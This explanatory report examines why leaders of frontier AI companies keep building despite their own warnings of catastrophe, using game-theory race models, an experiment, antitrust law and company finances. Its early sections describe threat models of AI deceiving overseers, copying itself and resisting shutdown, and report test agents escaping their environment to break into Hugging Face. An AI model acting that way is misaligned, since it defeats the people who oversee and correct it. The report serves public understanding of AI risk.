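# Why leaders of frontier AI companies keep building despite their own warnings of catastrophe

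## Who has warned of catastrophe, and who is still building?

Frontier AI companies train AI systems at or near the limit of current capabilities. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Microsoft also trains its own models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until 2026 and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its AI division.

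Most of these leaders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and several have signed warnings that it could lead to human extinction. Their companies are still training more capable models.

### What they mean by catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including mass death and loss of human control over AI. People in the industry see several ways such harm could happen. One is misuse, because AI could make it much easier to design a biological weapon or to cripple critical infrastructure with a cyberattack. Another is that an AI system acting on its own could deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself to other machines and resist attempts to shut it down.

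Most of the talk of extinction stems from concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, called this the nightmare scenario because the process could advance faster than humans can understand it and produce systems too capable for their creators to control. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, and no company has shown that it can do this for a superintelligence.

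The leaders warn of somewhat different dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Altman named two dangers in September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. The first was that humans lose control of AI. The second was that AI works exactly as its owner wishes, and one person, company or country uses it to dominate everyone else. A company could solve alignment completely and still bring about the second danger.

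In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the worry about losing control of AI is no longer purely hypothetical.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by hundreds of scientists and executives. They called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and later moved to Microsoft. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed, along with Microsoft's chief technology officer and its chief scientific officer. Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,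 two of the scientists whose research made present-day AI possible.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The organizers kept the sentence short to make it easier for people to voice a severe concern and see how many others shared it. As a result, the signatories committed themselves to very little. They gave no probability or date, and they did not say how extinction might come about or ask anyone to stop building. An executive could therefore sign it and then start training a larger model without contradicting it.

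Two months earlier, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had gone further, calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed that letter and founded xAI the same year.

Early in 2025, Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, observed that most of the companies had stopped expressing concern about AI's dangers and had turned to its benefits. By the autumn of 2026, the concern had returned and was louder than before.

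### What each leader says now

Amodei is the most explicit. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly," a phrase that covers more than extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small." He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of ruin. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

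Altman published his own post the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him asking for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Altman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. He also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." These positions are compatible only if someone can tell where the limit is and stop before reaching it.

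In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds at least half like a joke. Asked for a probability in October 2025, he gave no specific figure but said the risk was more than zero and big enough to take seriously.

Hassabis has been similarly unwilling to give a number. In February 2024 he would say only that the probability was above zero and that the matter deserved very careful research. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* has him asking for safeguards in the "precious window" before artificial general intelligence, or AGI, arrives. (OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work; other companies use the term more loosely.)

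Musk's reported estimate of the risk is higher than his tone suggests. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). This account is second-hand, though it matches the range that others have long attributed to Musk. When asked about extinction on stage a few days later, Musk replied that he hated to disappoint anyone but we will all die one day anyway. He added that it would be bad if AI seized control of military systems and, for example, ordered a nuclear weapon launched, as Haberler reported in *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026).

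Suleyman's signature of 2023 places him among those who have warned, but it comes with no estimate.

### Who does not share the warning

Zuckerberg belongs in a different group. He did not sign in 2023, and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist but has since left the company, has been one of the best-known skeptics. In April 2024 LeCun put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%, lower than that of an asteroid wiping us out. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, has put it at zero.

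Someone who holds such a view may be mistaken, but his decision to build is not puzzling. The puzzle arises for Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman. Zuckerberg's case is less clear than LeCun's, since a person can decline to sign a statement without disagreeing with it. Meta still belongs in the comparison because it competes for the same engineers and customers, and its actions affect what the others think they can risk doing.

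### How the question reached the public

Until September 2026, mostly specialists discussed this. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade." He accused both former employers of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 110 million views.

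Coxon also tried to explain why his colleagues carry on, in remarks quoted by TheWrap. He said that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic understand it well, he said, but they are locked in a race and believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. In such a race, each company develops faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals held back.

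The departing employee's accusation gained force from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the rest of the post, which Axios printed in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from present models low, but he worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce and said it was moving faster than the company had expected.

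Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer." OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, that same week.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that other AI researchers backed the extinction warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Some readers thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, while others saw it as fear-based marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

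Other chief executives then backed Amodei's new call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Altman endorsed it on September 12, and Musk responded, "Dario is right," which became the title of Bates (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, called it a rare moment of public agreement among fierce competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less impressed, and pointed out that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while he was ahead.

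In October, Coxon went further and told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of advanced AI on the current path, and could go extinct as a result. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk is.

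### What the percentages are worth

People in the field call an estimate of this kind a "p(doom)," short for probability of doom. These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's is for a very bad outcome of some kind, and the figure that Cruz relayed from Musk is for the destruction of humanity, both with no date. The estimates are easily confused. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives 2030 as the deadline for Hubinger's estimate, which is closer to Coxon's "end of the decade" than to Hubinger's ten years.

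Shendruk's main complaint is a good one, however. These percentages look like measurements, but no data support them, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century. The gap between the two figures shows how widely the answers varied. Axios noted that inside an AI lab, "10%" can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

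Whatever the exact probability of catastrophe, the leaders have said repeatedly over several years that they consider the danger real and not negligible. That is reason enough to ask why they keep building. Almost nobody would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety put the chance of a crash at one in ten, and most people would refuse at one in a hundred.

The leaders, their defenders and their critics have put forward five main explanations:

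- Competition leaves no room to slow down, because a company that holds back loses ground to rivals that do not.
- The money is too good, for the companies and their investors as well as for the leaders themselves.
- Governments will not act, so a company that waits for binding rules (legal duties that apply to every company and carry a penalty) will wait in vain.
- Someone worse would build it otherwise, so stopping would not reduce the risk; this is the replaceability argument.
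- The warnings are insincere, and the people who issue them do not believe them or have other reasons for making them.

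## How can competition push companies into a risk that none of them wants?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all his rivals joined. He said he thought he would. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which rivals slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it.

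Firms can end up in a race that all of them would rather avoid, even if every leader is sincere about the danger and nobody makes a mistake. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how this happens with only two firms.

### Two firms and a prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each must choose whether to race or go more slowly. The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow the pattern the industry describes, in which racing makes a firm more likely to win and makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone.

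- If both race, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each firm is equally likely to win.
- If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and the racer wins 90% of the time.
- If both pace, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and each is again equally likely to win.

A firm collects the prize only if it wins and there is no catastrophe. If there is a catastrophe, it suffers a loss, L, which is as large as the firm itself counts it. Its payoff is therefore:

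(chance of no catastrophe × chance of winning × 100) − (chance of catastrophe × L)

When both race, each firm gets 0.80 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.20 × L, or 40 − 0.2L. The other cases work the same way:

| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | 40 − 0.2L | 76.5 − 0.15L |
| Firm paces | 8.5 − 0.15L | 47.5 − 0.05L |

Whatever the value of L, both firms do better if both pace than if both race. Each firm's odds of winning are the same either way, but when both pace, the prize is more likely to survive and the catastrophe is less likely to happen.

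A firm can't choose for its rival, though. If it expects the rival to race, racing too raises its expected prize from 8.5 to 40, a gain of 31.5. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which adds 0.05L to the firm's expected loss. The gain is larger as long as L is below 630. If the firm expects the rival to pace, racing raises its expected prize from 47.5 to 76.5, a gain of 29. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by ten points, which adds 0.1L to the expected loss, so the gain is larger as long as L is below 290.

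Those two thresholds divide the game into three ranges, as these payoffs show:

| Loss the firm counts (L) | Both race | Races alone | Paces alone | Both pace | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 61.5 | −6.5 | 42.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 250 | −10 | 39 | −29 | 35 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 400 | −40 | 16.5 | −51.5 | 27.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 700 | −100 | −28.5 | −96.5 | 12.5 | Pace, whatever the rival does |

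When L is below 290, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm races because racing is its best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both paced. At an L of 250, both firms expect to lose money by racing, but either would expect to lose more if it paced while the other raced.

When L is between 290 and 630, each firm does best to match the other. If both pace or both race, neither gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pace. With L at 400, a firm should pace if it is at least 51% sure that its rival will. With L at 300, it needs to be about 94% sure. When L is above 630, each firm does best to pace even if the other races.

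### Whose losses count?

The firms' behavior therefore depends heavily on L, and a firm has reason to count far less than the whole loss. A company can lose no more than its assets, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would be what economists call an externality, because it would fall on people who own no part of the company and had no say in its decision.

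If the prize of 100 stands for $1 trillion, the threshold of 630 stands for $6.3 trillion. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services each year, so losing one year's output would put L above 10,000, even without counting the deaths. A firm that took that loss as its own would pace without waiting for its rival.

Company leaders and their families would also die in an extinction, which should make the leaders consider more than their company's finances. But a leader who weighs only his own life and the lives of those close to him still leaves out about eight billion other people.

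### More rivals, less safety

Before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

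Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The quantity *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with the advantage a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster for *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

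A team that cuts back on safety gets a slightly better chance of winning, but it also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team has fewer such cases when there are five teams than when there are two, so it loses less by cutting back.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds once each team knows how capable both are. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut safety almost to nothing. In later models, information has nearly the opposite effect because firms can respond to what they see.

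### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone equally gives nobody a reason to hold back, however large it is.

In Tan's model, two players decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and the leader wins its full value, *V*; otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. In a winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are:

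- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. A player will deploy once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region," where competition drives players to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger: if *D* doubles to 400, the upper figure rises to 112.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

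This result depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at that same moment, with the same chance of catastrophe. In Tan's model, safety research can reduce the danger over time, but a player who waits gets no benefit from this because the rival doesn't wait.

The two-firm example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the rival is racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whatever the firm does. Racing gives the firm 40 − 0.2L, and pacing gives it 8 − 0.2L. Racing is better by 32 whatever L is, so even a firm that counted all of humanity's loss would race. If the firm's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by just one point, to 19%, the firm will pace if L is above 3,190. In the original example, its restraint lowered the chance by five points, and the threshold was 630.

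So L drops out only if a firm's own choice makes no difference to the chance of catastrophe. A leader who cares very much about human survival may still race if he believes that his company's restraint would change nothing. (Whether that belief is true is what people dispute when they argue about replaceability.)

The problem gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose *D*, the loss from a catastrophe, is 200, and a player believes its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%. The player thinks that going first avoids an expected loss of 20, which exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would deploy even if the AGI had no commercial value. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium." It grows with *D*, so the players who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

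Tan contrasts this model with one from researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, who found that the race becomes a coordination game when a catastrophe would be harmful enough, as in the range between 290 and 630. He attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND players choose before the race begins and his are already in it. The example raises the more basic question of whether holding back makes the world any safer. In a real race it probably does, at least a little, because a company at the frontier pushes its rivals and gives them results to build on.

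### When can pacing last?

A single choice between racing and pacing leaves out the fact that real companies watch one another for years and can change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger until one firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once that happens, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever.

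The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model measures by the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing as bad as it actually is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, *β* the rate at which profit shrinks with the rival's capability, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed.

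- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

These are the same three ranges as in the two-firm example, except that here the hazard varies instead of the loss. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit.

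In this middle range, both firms would prefer to pace but can still get stuck racing. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm with a small lead that tries slowing down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A firm that only maximizes profit won't accept even that small loss.

The firms in this model consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered some of society's losses. Faster safety research and more patient firms would help too.

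Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could promise to pace but race in private, building a lead before anyone noticed. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. The paper suggests that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, so that cheating would quickly bring a response.

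*Racing to the Precipice* and later work differ on whether information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts it to cut corners. In the later work, firms can respond to one another, so a firm that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop but never restart, and examines trust as well as visibility. Each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and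 faster detection can make waiting more attractive.

On this view, the statements at the World Economic Forum had value because they gave each company some reason to think its rival might stop. But neither company could check what the other was doing in private.

### How much of the race is about winning?

Two forces push the firms in the example to race: the prize goes mostly to whoever is faster, and each firm ignores most of the harm it may cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each force contributes.

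In Gan's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. That rule ignores losses to the rest of the world, so even three purely selfish companies would slow down this much if they could decide together.

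Gan then asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company demands a reduction of 8.3 points:

- 0.25 points because it would rather have its profits sooner;
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger it adds;
- 7.5 points because delay worsens its odds of winning the prize.

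The share of the common rule's improvement that comes from ending the contest to win depends on which incentive changes first. If speed first stopped affecting who won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement. If each company first had to count all the danger it adds, ending the contest would account for only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

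These figures rest on assumptions and do not measure the real industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder after the other two forces are counted. The results still support the more modest finding that impatience and disregard for others cannot by themselves explain a race that fast.

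The two-firm example has the same feature. If the firms split the prize equally no matter who won, neither would gain by racing, and pacing would be best even if L were zero. Tan recommends prize-sharing for this reason, and also recommends large deposits that a company would forfeit if it deployed an AI without independent safety certification.

Gan also estimates the effect of one company slowing down alone. In the model, if it cut its capability research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals would also cut theirs, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by the common rule, which applies to all three companies.

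More safety work without a limit on speed also leaves the risk high. When every company in Gan's model raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by racing faster. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% when a common rule on speed accompanies the same safety work.

### What people do in a race

These models all assume that players calculate well and care only about their payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

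Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a £2 bonus.

The winner also risked losing everything earned in the game. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices. For a winner who always chose unsafe development, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

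Participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, though the researchers had predicted that they would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants made unsafe choices 64% of the time. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. People were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and in the simpler statistical models this more than doubled the odds. This pattern fits the middle range of the two-firm game, where each firm does best by matching the other.

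The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose safe development, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

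The experiment also cannot show how people would have behaved without competition, because every participant had a rival. The danger threatened only the winner's own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. And playing a short online game for a few pounds is very different from running a frontier AI company. At most, the experiment shows that many people will keep taking a large risk when they have a rival, and that they tend to copy a rival who takes one.

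### Why can't the companies just agree to slow down?

If both firms prefer to pace, the natural solution is a contract that penalizes racing. In the two-firm example, a penalty of 32 would be enough because it is more than a firm can gain by racing. Pacing would then be the best choice at every value of L. A law with the same penalty would have the same effect.

A contract works only if someone can tell who is racing, though, and that is hard to see when much of the relevant work happens inside the companies. The contract would also have to include every serious competitor, and American companies have little power to bind Chinese ones. Even a company that trusted its present rivals might worry about a new one.

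Antitrust law could also deter AI companies from agreeing to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output, and penalties can include triple damages and prison. An agreement to delay better AI models could look a lot like an agreement to limit output, even if its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. If the agreement were illegal, courts wouldn't enforce it, so the companies couldn't rely on a contract to hold each other to their promises.

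US antitrust law allows some cooperation. Gan notes that US authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the "rule of reason," which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He thinks regulators could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

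Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from working together on safety, even if their fears have little legal basis. The forms of cooperation he considers useful include joint testing, sharing incident reports, and an agreement to pause if models cross certain danger thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead proposes such guidance, as well as legislation to protect responsible cooperation.

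Antitrust law only partly excuses companies for not slowing down. It is an obstacle to a private agreement between them, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, and it generally doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking Congress for a law that would slow them all down.

### Is it really about incentives?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods, think explanations like these are overdone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they accept that incentives play a part. An engineer gets money, status and interesting problems, and may think that his own work hardly changes the odds of catastrophe. But they doubt that this is the main reason most of the companies carry on, because the people building a machine that kills everyone would die too.

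Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on psychology. They write that people in AI have grown used to risks that other engineers would find appalling. Bridge builders, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei once put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, then stressed the 75% to 90% chance that everything would be fine. Founders also tend to be optimists who become attached to a solution before anyone has tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some founders accept the argument about extinction in the abstract without feeling that it could happen to them and their children.

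Much of this is guesswork about what other people think, as they partly acknowledge, though they know many of the people concerned. Their historical examples, such as the rocket pioneer Max Valier, who was killed by one of his own engines in 1930, show that clever people sometimes destroy themselves, but not how often this happens or whether AI executives are making the same kind of mistake.

The psychological account is also more compatible with the game than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The chance of catastrophe and the loss L are inputs to the game, and the account helps explain why a leader might set both too low. An optimist underestimates the chance, and someone who has never really imagined the catastrophe underestimates the loss.

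Their objection is stronger when applied to why people joined the race, because competition can explain why a company finds it hard to stop racing but is a much weaker explanation for why anyone would found one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI researchers now often say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but that people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began.

Musk's statements don't fit either side neatly. In June 2025 he said that he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to "make Terminator real," until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not." That belief removes L from the calculation. But he also said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen," a preference that none of the race models includes.

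## How far do money and ownership decide what the companies do?

In the race models, the winner gets a prize. Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed a large part of the prize they hope to win, because they have promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and expect to pay with revenue from better AI systems. These commitments make slowing down more expensive. Whether anyone inside a company can accept that expense for safety depends on who elects its directors and what the law allows those directors to do.

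### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, it raised about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering (IPO) in history. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, beating the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX set in June. The shares closed that day at about $97. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) puts the company's value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion.

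The higher figure fits the share count better. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That implies about 17 billion shares before the offering, worth more than $1.6 trillion at the closing price.

Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales. Five of the seven companies already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so some of this money will go back to the companies that paid it.

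Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter and about twelve times that of a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. It would have made a profit without that charge and stock-based pay.

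OpenAI is smaller and further from profit. Its revenue for the same quarter rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, but its adjusted losses widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). In its latest fundraising, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Thirteen months earlier, current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI has put off its own IPO until at least 2027.

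OpenAI's growth has since stalled, at least for now. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's sales were running at the same pace as two months before, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

The companies' spending plans are much larger than their revenue. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases through 2045, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in computing spending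 by 2030.

### Why is a delay so expensive?

Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill even if its customers use little, but most of those customers pay only for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) points out this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about meeting these commitments: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

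The computing bill for the next year averages about $5.9 billion a month. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. If revenue grew by another 47% in the following quarter, it would reach $25 billion for the quarter, but if a delayed model kept it at $17 billion, Anthropic would have $8 billion less to put toward the same computing bill. A delay probably wouldn't stop all growth, since existing models would still bring in revenue, so this example is closer to the worst case than to a forecast.

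New models do seem to influence which company customers choose, though. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's recovery that quarter came as demand for its newer models picked up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the company's filing as a plan for recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On that reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on the process that most worries its own safety researchers.

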